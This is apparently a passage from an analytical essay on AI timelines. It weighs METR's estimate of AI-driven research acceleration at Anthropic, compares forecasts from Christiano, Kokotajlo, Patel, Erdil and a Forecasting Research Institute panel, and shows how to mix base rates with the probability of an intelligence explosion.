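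The argument about self-improvement is harder to answer with past cases. The main evidence for it is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes in detail. METR compared Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks before and after October 2025, and estimated that the scores grew 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

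With models from all developers included, the estimate falls to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration never happened. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but also that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

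The recent time-horizon trend already includes any speed-up that has happened so far, so adding it to a forecast would count it twice. The speed-up should raise a forecast only if the feedback gets stronger from here, and the forecasters of late 2026 disagree about whether it will.

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) argues that AI will make the same rapid progress in AI development that it has made in mathematics. Patel's main evidence is that AI went from struggling with school math competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel says much AI research resembles the mathematics that AI does best, because it rewards persistence and combining known ideas, and because a company needs only to find out whether a method works. The essay also cites Anthropic's report that Claude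 was leading more than 26 percent of the company's AI research work by August, up from under 1 percent in February.

One weakness of the analogy is that a computer can check a proof with little computing power, whereas testing an idea for a new model may take a large share of a company's chips. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil says there is too little evidence to be confident that better AI can keep speeding up research with a fixed supply of computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project replies that full automation of AI research looks close, and that weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data would disappear soon afterward.

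Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. He gives the shortest timeline, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). The table lists these views alongside those of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | About a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down | The current pace of development and a rapid feedback loop |
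| Kokotajlo | More than 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 | How close AI research seems to full automation |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 | Results in mathematics and the measured speed-up of AI research |
| Erdil | 10 to 20% for an intelligence explosion within three years; median of 2040 for full automation | Doubt that the feedback loop can run on fixed computing power |
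| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters) for AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it comes this century | Many people's separate judgements, collected in April and May 2026 |

The panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and before METR's assessment, so its members might give earlier dates now. The short timelines, however, are not independent of each other. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project among those who revised or restated their views after METR's assessment. All three were responding to the same report, much of which is redacted, so their forecasts should not be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

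The forecasts also differ in their milestones, which alone can account for decades of difference between them. Sarma and colleagues point out that one survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. None of the forecasts in the table is about how many firms will use agents. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees with critics that today's models lack learning abilities they would need to take over most office jobs.

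A forecaster can allow for the dispute without settling it. Let *q* be the probability of an intelligence explosion before the deadline:

P(event) = q × P(event if there is an explosion) + (1 − q) × P(event from base rates)

Suppose the earlier prediction about unsupervised agents in large firms by the end of 2029 has a probability of 15 percent from base rates and 80 percent after an explosion. Its overall probability is then 25 percent if *q* is 15 percent, in the middle of Erdil's range, and 48 percent if *q* is 50 percent. The disagreement over *q* hardly matters for the share of organisations with agents in mid-2027, because the deadline is near and most of the adopters have already made their plans.

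Some evidence that could change *q* should arrive soon. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink long timelines if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. If METR's recent trend continues, agents would pass the first threshold on test tasks during 2027. Anthropic's 26 percent is about halfway to the second, though the company chose its own definition of "leading" the work.
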